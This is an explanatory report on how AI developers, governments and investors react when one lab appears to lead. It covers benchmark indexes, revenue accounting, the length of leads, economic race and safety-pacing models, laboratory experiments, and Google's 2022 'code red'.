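# How rivals, governments, investors and the public respond when one AI developer pulls ahead

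## What does it mean for one AI developer to be visibly ahead?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. There are only a few, most of them American and the rest largely Chinese. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, one or another of them has at times appeared to pull ahead of the others, and competitors, governments, investors and the public have responded. It is hard to tell what they are responding to, because a lead usually arrives together with something else, such as an accident, a surprise or a political quarrel. Separating the two requires establishing who was ahead, on what measure, and for how long.

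OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models that run it. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a programming agent. Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, makes Muse, and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX has bought, makes Grok. The main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. They release many of their models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic make up most of the frontier market, and that every other company devoted to building models earned less than $1bn a year.

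A visible lead is an advantage that outsiders can see in test scores, revenue, users, valuation or a demonstrated capability, whereas an internal lead is an advantage in models that a developer has built but not released.

### Test scores

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for a year or two at most, because once several models score near 100% it no longer separates them. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number by fitting a curve to each benchmark:

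expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here C is the model's general capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the steepness of its curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score one half. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability changes the score a lot, but only when C is close to d. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from overlapping results. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and equal gaps should represent equal gains in capability.

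The method has known weaknesses. Developers report some of the scores themselves and may pick flattering ones, so Epoch also uses its own test runs and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train towards particular benchmarks, and a highly specialised model may score low overall despite excelling in its field. Old scores also change because Epoch refits the whole index as results come in. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160. The table behind a later Epoch AI analysis lists GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, 161.3 to 161.0. The uncertainty range around each score is more than ten points wide, so neither ranking is strong evidence of which model was ahead.

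Epoch AI found that the best available score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a two-point lead equals roughly seven weeks of progress. A lead can also be converted into a difference in time horizon, a measure published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. When Epoch launched its index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, a model with a two-point lead can handle tasks about a third longer.

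When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two respected indexes ranked different models first. Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on the software-engineering benchmarks alone Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). The same month, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compiles a competing index, placed Fable 5.1 first and Astra second.

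In late November, rankings of newer models still disagreed about which developer led. Michael Parekh's newsletter scoreboard of 26 November, in *AI* (2026), showed the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at about 174 on Epoch's index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had meanwhile passed a Google model to top the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a third test, made up of 206 tasks in fields from chip design to law, but called it bad at software engineering.

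Much of the dispute, then, is about how heavily to weigh programming. Any of these rankings can also be given too much weight. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave both models and four others tasks from Epoch's daily work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

### Revenue and tokens

Anthropic's lead looks clearest in revenue. In 2025 OpenAI earned $13bn, nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. Anthropic overtook it during 2026. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, shows revenue of $33.24bn over nine months, including $11.56bn in the second quarter and $16.96bn in the third, which leaves about $4.7bn for the first. OpenAI has not published accounts, but the Indian news site Asianet Newsable cited figures from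 the technology outlet The Information of $5.7bn, $6.7bn and $10bn for the same three quarters. On these numbers, OpenAI was still ahead in the first quarter but far behind by the second. Anthropic's figures deserve more confidence because they come from a prospectus, which is a legal document, while OpenAI's come from press reports.

Most headlines instead report the run rate, which is recent revenue (often a single month's) scaled up to a year. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1bn at the start of 2025 to $9bn at the end of that year and a reported $65bn by the end of July 2026 (You and Bye). OpenAI's rose from $13bn in August 2025 to over $40bn a year later. When a company is growing fast, its run rate at the end of a quarter will exceed four times the quarter's booked revenue, so the two measures shouldn't be compared directly.

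The revenue figures also differ because OpenAI and Anthropic count sales through cloud providers differently. Providers such as Amazon offer the companies' models to their own customers and keep a share of the revenue. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, worked through an example with the accounting professor Francine McKenna. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own share. US accounting rules permit both treatments, depending on who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

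This explains a conflict in the reports about OpenAI's revenue. In September 2026 several outlets put its run rate near $70bn. In October the Financial Times, as summarised in Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, cited documents showing close to $50bn at the end of September. Mills's sources said the higher number was an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted a direct comparison. The Wall Street Journal then reported a run rate of about $50bn at the end of November, which Gupta, in *OpenAI's annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch*, described as largely unchanged over two months. Parekh, writing the same week, still put OpenAI on course for about $70bn. Most likely, both numbers are roughly right and measure different things.

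The restatement allows a rough conversion between the two companies' revenue figures. If $50bn on OpenAI's method equals $70bn on Anthropic's, then OpenAI's $10bn third quarter becomes about $14bn, still short of Anthropic's $17bn. Parekh put Anthropic's run rate at $81bn in late November, which is more than 60% above $50bn but only about 16% above $70bn. The correction therefore removes most of the apparent gap, though Anthropic still leads. The ratio may have changed since September, because it depends on how much OpenAI sells through partners.

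Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture capital investor in OpenAI, argues for watching token volume instead of revenue. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process and generate, and developers charge business customers by the token. In an interview reported by Asianet Newsable, Khosla dismissed quarterly sales as a short-term measure and asked what the position would be in 2030. He said that OpenAI's spending on computing gives it a cost advantage, and that its lower prices are winning it a larger share of the tokens both companies supply.

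Khosla has a financial stake in the answer, but the argument has some merit. A token counts once whether the customer buys it directly or through Amazon, which avoids the accounting problem. Revenue can also rise because a company charges more for the same use. A Semafor columnist found that a $20 monthly subscription ran out faster on Claude Code than on Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and suggested that Anthropic was maximising revenue while OpenAI held back.

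But a price cut can raise token volume without any improvement in the product, and two models may use very different numbers of tokens on the same job. The larger problem is that outsiders cannot check the figures. The Semafor column listed what one would need to know, including daily tokens, the share that customers pay for and the average price, all as open questions.

### Users, valuation and a single capability

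OpenAI easily has the most users. Mint reported that ChatGPT had 1.2bn weekly users in November 2026, almost 100m of them paying, while Anthropic's prospectus barely mentioned consumers. There are small signs of change. Asianet Newsable cited data showing that downloads of Claude in India had risen more than fifteenfold in a year while ChatGPT's fell 21%. But downloads count new users, and a product that most people already have will add fewer of them.

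Valuations did not settle which developer was ahead, even after Anthropic listed on the stock market that month. Asianet Newsable put Anthropic's market value at about $1.8tn after its first day of trading, against $1.27tn for OpenAI, which remained private. A week later, Parekh put Anthropic at about $1.2tn "on its traded shares" and OpenAI at $1.25tn. Anthropic was well ahead by the first estimate, but the two companies were nearly level by the second. Parekh's lower figure for Anthropic may cover only some classes of share.

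A developer can also stand out through one capability that alarms people, whatever its general ranking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and gave it first to selected partners in a restricted release. Epoch AI's model table lists an early version of Mythos Preview without an index score. Epoch's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 flaws of high or critical severity in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing is consistent with Mythos having contributed, and Anthropic's partners were already using it to find and fix bugs, but the total doesn't show which flaws it found. OpenAI later had a comparable system, GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser in testing. PYMNTS reported that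 it was open only to approved security customers.

### Leads that outsiders cannot see

Anthropic's lead with Mythos was internal until the company chose to describe it publicly. Internal leads mostly become known through such announcements, and the developer decides what to reveal and when.

OpenAI gave a partial view of its own position in November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal record of perplexity. Perplexity measures how often a model fails to predict the next word in a text, so lower is better. Parekh read the values off OpenAI's chart, which plots the logarithm: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 0.91 for GPT-4, 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI had not released. On this measure, the unreleased model was further ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, than GPT-6.2 Astra was ahead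 of GPT-6 Astra.

This shows a gap between the models OpenAI has and the models it sells. It cannot show a lead over Anthropic or Google, because each company measures perplexity on its own data, as Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity also misses the gains a model makes by reasoning at length before it answers. Anthropic's claims about its unreleased models likewise rest on the company's word until outsiders can test them.

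### How long leads last

GPT-4 held first place on Epoch's index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Claude 3 Opus was the first of 17 models to lead the index between then and June 2026. Their median time in first place was about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days. Epoch counts any higher estimate, however small the difference, as a change of leader, and notes that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of these periods.

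These tenures are for individual models, and a company often replaces its own, so its lead can last longer than any one model's. Grouped by company, Epoch's dates and scores show that OpenAI led from September 2024 to late March 2025, and again from mid-April to 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google then led for 23 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and regained first place, which it held through June 2026. Over those 21 months, OpenAI was out of first place for only about six weeks, both times behind Google.

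Public perception changed much more. Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones*, from spring 2026, described OpenAI as seemingly unstoppable until the previous autumn, then Google as the laboratory to beat, and then Anthropic as in control of the public narrative after its coding tool went viral and its sales to businesses overtook OpenAI's. Anthropic never ranked first on Epoch's index during this period. Customers and the press saw it as the leader because of its revenue and popular product, so people responding to "the leader" in those months were not necessarily responding to the company with the best test scores.

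Epoch's count of 17 ends in June 2026, and the lead has changed since. GPT-6 Astra led in September with a score of 166, and by late November Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first at about 174.

### Six episodes

Six moments between 2022 and 2026 supply most of the evidence on how people respond to a lead. One of them, the release of DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025, is unusual because R1 never led. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind and never closer than four. The website DropThe nevertheless recalled R1 as a shock, a model that matched o1 at a fraction of the cost, and wrote of its "reign".

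R1 is a useful comparison because it was a surprise catch-up. A strong reaction to it cannot have been a reaction to a developer taking first place, though it may have been a reaction to a shrinking American lead, the model's low price or its developer's nationality.

| Date | Episode | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, then GPT-4 | A hugely popular product, then nearly a year at the top of the Epoch index |
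| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | A cheap open-weight model close to the American leaders, without passing them |
| November 2025 | Google releases Gemini 3 | First place on the Epoch index for 23 days |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview | One alarming capability, finding software flaws unaided, under restricted release |
| September 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | First on the Epoch index by two points, second to Claude Fable 5.1 at Artificial Analysis |
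| November 2026 | Anthropic lists on the stock market | Higher revenue than OpenAI, with the two companies' best models level on the Epoch index |

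## What do race models and experiments predict when one competitor pulls ahead?

Economists have modelled races between firms since around 1980, mostly with patents in mind. A patent rewards the first inventor and leaves the runner-up with little, so a firm that falls behind has to decide whether to keep spending. The models fit AI less well, because a developer in second place still earns billions. But they are useful because they isolate the response to a lead, with firms reacting only to who is ahead and by how much, not to accidents, surprises or political quarrels. More recent models add danger, which changes the predictions considerably.

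### Why a small lead can end a race

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, studied when a race stays competitive and when one firm ends up researching alone. In their first model, two firms pursue a patent worth V. Research costs c per unit of time, and a firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment, μ, rises with the time it has already spent. Its expected profit at each moment, μV − c, is negative at first and positive once the firm has enough experience. One firm researching alone would make money overall, but two firms would lose money if both stayed to the end.

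Under these assumptions, a firm that starts even a day earlier ends up racing alone. Both firms gain experience at the same rate, so the early starter is always first to reach the point where it would break even against a competitor. From then on it will not leave, and the later firm, which would still lose money by staying, has to drop out. Both firms can foresee this, so the later firm quits immediately, even though discovery is partly luck and its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's. This result is called ε-preemption, where ε (epsilon) stands for an arbitrarily small head start.

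The result depends on the leader being able to guarantee that it stays ahead, so it can fail if the research has stages. If a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the patent itself, the firm that is behind may get lucky, make that invention first and move ahead, which is called leapfrogging. In the second stage, where the chance of discovery is a constant θ and costs are c₂, a firm working alone expects (θV − c₂)/(r + θ), with r as the discount rate. If both firms reach that stage, each expects the smaller amount (θV − c₂)/(r + 2θ), because its competitor may win the patent first. Depending on the costs and probabilities, a follower in the first stage quits at once, researches for a limited time, or carries on unless the leader finishes the stage early.

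Delayed information has a similar effect. If each firm sees the other's progress only after a lag, a follower can catch up before the leader responds. As the lag shrinks towards zero, even the smallest head start again decides the race.

Between the two extremes, firms compete hard when they are nearly level, and the follower drops out once the gap is large enough. Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for a competitor's tendency to spend less or give up when far behind. In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader makes a greater effort than the follower, and the firms' efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) finds the same two results for a race with two stages. In an earlier model, from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985), the eventual winner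 often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor, and any effect of competition on the winner is limited to the first stage.

### A race worked through

A simple invented race shows where these results come from. Each period, a firm can pay 8 for a 50% chance of moving forward one step. The first firm to finish wins 100, and two firms that finish in the same period split it. The leader is one step from the finish and pays to try every period. Money later is worth as much as money now.

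Take a rival that is level with the leader. In any period there is a one-in-four chance that both finish, which gives the rival 50, and a one-in-four chance that it finishes alone and gets 100. There is also a one-in-four chance that the leader wins and a one-in-four chance that neither moves and the race repeats. Its expected gain V₀ must satisfy

V₀ = −8 + ¼ × 50 + ¼ × 100 + ¼ × V₀

so V₀ = 29.5/0.75, or about 39.3.

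A rival one step behind cannot win this period. Half the time the leader finishes and the race is over. One time in four the rival draws level, which is worth 39.3, and one time in four nothing changes:

V₁ = −8 + ¼ × 39.3 + ¼ × V₁

This gives V₁ ≈ 2.4, so the rival stays in, but only just. A rival two steps behind can at best move to a position worth 2.4:

V₂ = −8 + ¼ × 2.4 + ¼ × V₂

This gives V₂ ≈ −9.9. The rival would lose about 10 by staying until the race ended, so it quits.

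The same method gives the leader's expected gains and the value of a single attempt, which is how much the attempt adds to a firm's expected winnings before subtracting the 8 the firm pays for it.

| Rival's position | Rival's expected gain | Leader's expected gain | Value of one attempt to the rival | Value of one attempt to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 39 | 39 | 28 | 28 |
| One step behind | 2 | 69 | 9 | 23 |
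| Two steps behind | −10 if it stays, so it quits | 84 | Under 1 | 8 |

An attempt to advance is worth most when the firms are level, because it is then most likely to change who wins. When one firm is a step ahead, it still has a strong reason to try, but the follower has only a weak one. Once the rival has quit, an attempt is worth exactly what it costs the leader, so the leader could wait a period without losing anything.

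When a rival quits depends heavily on the prize and the cost of each attempt. If winning paid 300 instead of 100, a rival two steps behind would expect to gain a little over 1 and would stay. If an attempt cost 10 instead of 8, a rival only one step behind would quit. So the same lead can end one race but not another, and a large enough prize can keep a rival spending even when it is far behind.

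The possibility of leapfrogging also keeps laggards in the race. Suppose the rival two steps behind can spend its 8 on a gamble that either finishes the race at once or achieves nothing. If the gamble succeeds, the rival gets 100 when the leader fails that period and 50 when the leader also finishes, or 75 on average. The gamble is worth taking if its chance of success is above 8/75, about 11%. So a firm that would give up on catching up step by step may still take this gamble.

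### What people do in laboratory races

Experimenters have tested these predictions by having people compete in races for money, with mixed results. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants at random and gave some a head start. Average effort was highest when the two were tied, lower for leaders and lowest for followers, as the models predict. Participants who started behind were less likely to win, and play moved closer to the models' predictions in the second half of each session.

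*Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, an earlier test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, found only limited support for it. Leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were far behind. As the gap widened, followers kept investing when the model predicted they would cut back, so the race did not become a monopoly. Tied competitors invested more near the end, but rivalry may not be the reason, since participants in general invested more as they progressed.

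In laboratory experiments, followers who are far behind consistently spend less than leaders, but the results for small gaps are mixed. Small gaps are the relevant case for AI developers, whose scores were within a few points of each other through most of 2026. These experiments therefore give no strong reason to expect a developer to cut back because it has dropped to second place.

### Adding danger

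In a patent race, the worst outcome for a firm is losing. If the technology can cause a disaster, a firm may also care how carefully the winner proceeded. A well-known early model of such a race is *Racing to the precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016). Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, class it with models in which developers decide only once how much safety to sacrifice to finish first.

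A small race of this kind can be solved by hand. Two developers each have a random capability between 0 and 1, and each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. Care slows a developer one for one, so the one with the higher capability minus care wins. The winner's system is safe with a probability equal to the winner's level of care, and otherwise it causes a disaster. The winner gets 1 if its system is safe and 0 if it causes a disaster. The loser always gets 0.

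Suppose the developers can see each other's capability. If the leader's care exceeds its lead, the follower can overtake it while still taking some care, and will do so. The leader therefore sets its care equal to its lead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses care of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the two are level, neither takes any care, and disaster is certain. The average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third, so the average chance of disaster is 67%.

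Now suppose that each developer must choose its care before either capability is known. In equilibrium both choose 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one developer adds a little care, x, its win becomes safer by x, and it wins half the time, so it gains x/2. But its chance of winning falls by x, and each win is worth 0.5, so it also loses x/2. The two effects cancel, so neither developer wants to change.

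In this race, more information raises the risk from 50% to 67%. A developer that discovers it is far ahead can take more care, but one that discovers its rival is close has to cut care almost to nothing, and close races are more common than lopsided ones. The effect of a lead on safety also depends on how badly the loser fares. If the loser received half the benefit when the winner's system was safe, the follower would have less reason to overtake, and the leader could take twice as much care with the same lead.

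For AI, this implies that a clear lead can make everyone safer, and that it can be dangerous when the lead narrows. This follows from the assumption that developers decide only once how careful to be and cannot respond to each other afterwards.

### Slowing down while ahead

Fudenberg and Koh drop that assumption. In their model, two firms choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Safety research and public preparedness set a threshold that rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm's technology is at or below this threshold. Once it rises above, both firms face a shared risk of a disaster that ends all their profits, and that risk does not fall as the technology moves further above the threshold.

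In one race model, a firm with capability A facing a competitor with capability B earns profit at the rate e^(αA − βB). Here α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, β measures how much its competitor's progress lowers it, and α is larger than β. Development costs nothing. The race has no end point, so a firm that takes the lead earns more but does not win outright.

The main result compares the risk from racing with two cutoffs when both firms are level and exactly at the safety threshold. The first cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth each firm gets if both race instead of moving forward at speed g. If the risk is below this cutoff, both firms race and cannot sustain pacing, which means deliberately slowing development to a safe speed. The second cutoff is (1 − g)α, the growth a firm gives up if it holds back alone while the other races. If the risk is above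 this cutoff, a firm gains by slowing even when the other races, so racing at every point is no longer an equilibrium.

When the risk is between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are possible, and each firm does best by doing what it expects the other to do. In one example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0 and the risk is 0.9. A firm with a small lead could slow down and let its competitor catch up. If the competitor then paces too, both firms are better off. If the competitor never stops racing, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 by racing throughout. Even this small loss, about 1.5%, is enough to make the leader race.

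In the pacing outcome, the leader and the follower behave almost the opposite way from firms in a patent race. The follower races to close the gap, while the leader stops or slows until its competitor or the safety threshold catches up. A leader too far above the threshold keeps racing, because a pause would be long and its existing models would remain dangerous throughout. The response to a lead therefore depends on how far the leader is ahead of its competitor and how far it is above the safety threshold, so two leads of the same size could produce different behaviour if one involved a much more dangerous capability.

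Fudenberg and Koh also model internal leads, supposing that each firm sees the other's models only when they are deployed, a fixed time after they are built. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g) times this lag before its competitor notices. If safety advances at half the maximum speed and the lag is six months, the cheating firm gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development. Pacing fails at any lag when the risk is low, works only if the lag is short enough when the risk is intermediate, and can work at any lag when the risk is high enough.

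Visibility therefore has different effects in different models. In the 1983 patent race, competition ends if firms can see each other's progress without delay, because the follower knows it cannot overtake. In the one-shot race with danger, information can lead firms to cut safety, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model it supports restraint. The effect depends on whether a firm can act on what it learns. Pacing holds because each firm knows that the other will start racing if it sees a breach, and a long delay in seeing the breach weakens that threat.

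Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance by having an outside evaluator such as METR work inside the company. OpenAI took only a partial step in that direction when it published its perplexity record, because competitors could not check it.

The model assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves. Nobody has measured either, so the model can't show which of its three regions AI developers are in. It also counts a disaster only as lost profit, so it understates how willing firms would be to pace if they cared about the harm to others.

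### When one developer slows alone

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much AI companies slow down when a rival does. In the model, three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

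Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against any competitor by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5. A company one year ahead of two level competitors wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. This advantage is much smaller than in a patent race, and it suits a market where customers can switch later.

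Racing companies spend half of their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the same capability research share for every company to maximise their joint payoff, they would finish in 69 months and face a 6% chance of catastrophe.

The difference arises because a company that delays bears the whole loss but receives only part of the benefit. Gan measures the benefit of waiting as a reduction in cumulative hazard, on a scale where a 75% chance of catastrophe equals 1.39. A racing company accepts one more month of delay only if it reduces hazard by at least 0.083, while under a common rule a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. The prize accounts for 0.075 of that 0.083. Most of the rest comes from each company counting only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates.

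Gan then held one company to a lower research share and calculated how the other two would respond.

| Research share of the company that slows | Research share its competitors choose | Chance of catastrophe if one company slows | Chance of catastrophe if all three slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Even if one company almost stops, the others cut research only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The others slow down because the company that held back is no longer a serious contender for the prize. With Gan's payoffs, the gain from arriving a month sooner is roughly a tenth smaller when two companies compete instead of three. If the prize were smaller, the others could speed up slightly when one company held back modestly.

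Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the prize so that companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The finding that the prize explains most of the racing therefore partly follows from these inputs. The finding is also weaker when the risk is lower. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, Gan attributes between 20% and 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule to the prize, depending on the order in which the calculation removes the causes.

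A larger limitation for the question of visible leads is that each company picks one research share and keeps it for the whole period, so no company can see another pull ahead and change course. Gan's result concerns a company known to have committed to going slowly, and the response to a lead that opens up midway could be different.

Gan also examined what happens if every company publishes all its capability findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, so companies can't win the prize by moving faster. Each company's research also shifts the frontier and the hazard for everyone, and companies slow to the pace that a common rule would set. Actual releases fall far short of this, since open-weight models arrive late and without much of the research behind them. Gan leaves out foreign competitors, who could use whatever the companies published.

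### An experiment on unsafe shortcuts

These models assume that firms calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when speed is risky. Their main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Participants played in pairs and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in each round. Safe moved them forward one step. Unsafe moved them forward one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

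The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers preregistered two predictions, that a higher maximum risk would lead people to choose Unsafe less often and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. The groups with maximum risks of 60% and 90% chose Unsafe about equally often, and a separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not significantly predict their choices.

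Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, using a regression to estimate how each factor changes the odds of choosing Unsafe. The opponent's last move was the strongest factor. If that move was Unsafe, the participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002), enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%.

Position in the race had a smaller effect. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048). A participant with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when level would have about a 43% chance when one step ahead and a 57% chance when one step behind. The estimate is barely significant at the 5% level, and it is not significant when the regression leaves out the participant's first-round choice (p = 0.113).

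The effect also seems to reverse in some situations. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, the relevant coefficients add up to +0.17, meaning a bigger lead went with slightly more unsafe play. So the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than the evidence. The finding that people copy an opponent's risk-taking is better supported, although it too came from unplanned analysis.

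The experiment's design limits what we can conclude about AI companies. Participants could not quit or spend less, so it did not test the discouragement effect. The setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt many others. Every pair raced under the same competitive rules, so the experiment cannot show whether more competition makes people act less safely. It does suggest that a lead could matter mostly through the leader's conduct, because rivals may copy a leader that visibly cuts corners but respond much less to one that is simply ahead.

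### Does an AI lead last long enough?

Whether these models apply to AI depends partly on how long a lead lasts. A competitor gives up only if it expects the leader to stay ahead until the prize is won. If leads in AI last a few weeks, rivals can always leapfrog the leader, and the models predict that everyone will keep competing. If a lead can become permanent, small differences between competitors matter much more.

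Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that leads fade too quickly to justify giving up safety rules to get them. He writes that AI capability is a kind of software and spreads easily, and that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He concludes that a country that deregulates to get ahead accepts lasting danger for a temporary advantage.

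There is good evidence that individual models hold only short leads, since they usually lose first place on Epoch's index within a few months. The evidence is weaker for countries, because Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind. That lag has been short but persistent, which the fall in the percentage gap from 9% to 2% does not show. A percentage gap can shrink as the leading models approach the top of a benchmark, even if the time needed to catch up stays the same.

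Those who expect a durable lead mostly accept that current leads are short, but they argue that a later one could last. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticizes this view after setting out the case for it at length. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. On this view, once AI can do much of the research that improves AI, progress could accelerate sharply, and whoever got there first could gain an economic and then a military advantage that nobody could reverse. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay on the next decade of AI was reportedly influential in Washington, predicting "a decisive economic and military advantage" from superintelligence.

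On this view, they say, racing resembles a prisoner's dilemma. They give each side a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this ignores the catastrophic risks that a race creates for the winner too, and they question whether the winner could dominate everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports the first objection if the danger is high enough. In the middle range of risk, a firm does better to hold back if its competitor does, so racing is not always the best choice.

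The size of a lead also depends on how quickly the follower can learn from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower country that advances through its own research and by absorbing about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower absorbs less as the gap narrows, so the last stretch is slow. A follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped completely. Gan took both numbers from the AI Futures Project's scenario and chose the absorption rate to fit them, so they are not evidence of how long catching up would take. The model then predicts that a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up from six months behind in 4.4 months.

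Gan's equations also suggest how both sides of the dispute could be right. In the full-speed scenario, capability runs from 0 to 1 over 18 months, and the second half of that progress happens in the last three months. A follower that starts six months behind is only about 0.06 below the leader at first. If it stays exactly six months behind, it is at about 0.29 when the leader reaches 1, the level at which the leader's systems surpass human scientists in every field.

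The dispute therefore depends on whether progress accelerates in this way, which Epoch's index could help test. The index has recently risen about 14 points a year, so a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of roughly eight points. If Chinese models stayed seven months behind while the gap grew well beyond eight points, that would be early evidence that the same lead was becoming more valuable.

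## What do rival developers do when they fall behind?

The race models predict that a competitor will cut its spending or quit once it is far enough behind. Most of the large AI developers that have fallen behind since 2022 have spent more instead. They moved staff onto the threatened product, cut prices and bought other companies. It is less clear whether they also became less careful.

### Two code reds

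Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design used by ChatGPT and other modern language models, and the company had let a small number of people try a chatbot called LaMDA. But OpenAI was first to offer a chatbot to everyone, releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red". ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* cited a New York Times report that Google had reassigned staff from research, trust and safety and other departments to build AI products until its conference in May.

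ChatGPT looked like the first serious threat in decades to Google's $149bn search business, according to a later New York Times article carried by Khaleej Times. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, returned for strategy meetings, and the company planned to unveil more than 20 products and a version of search with chatbot features during 2023.

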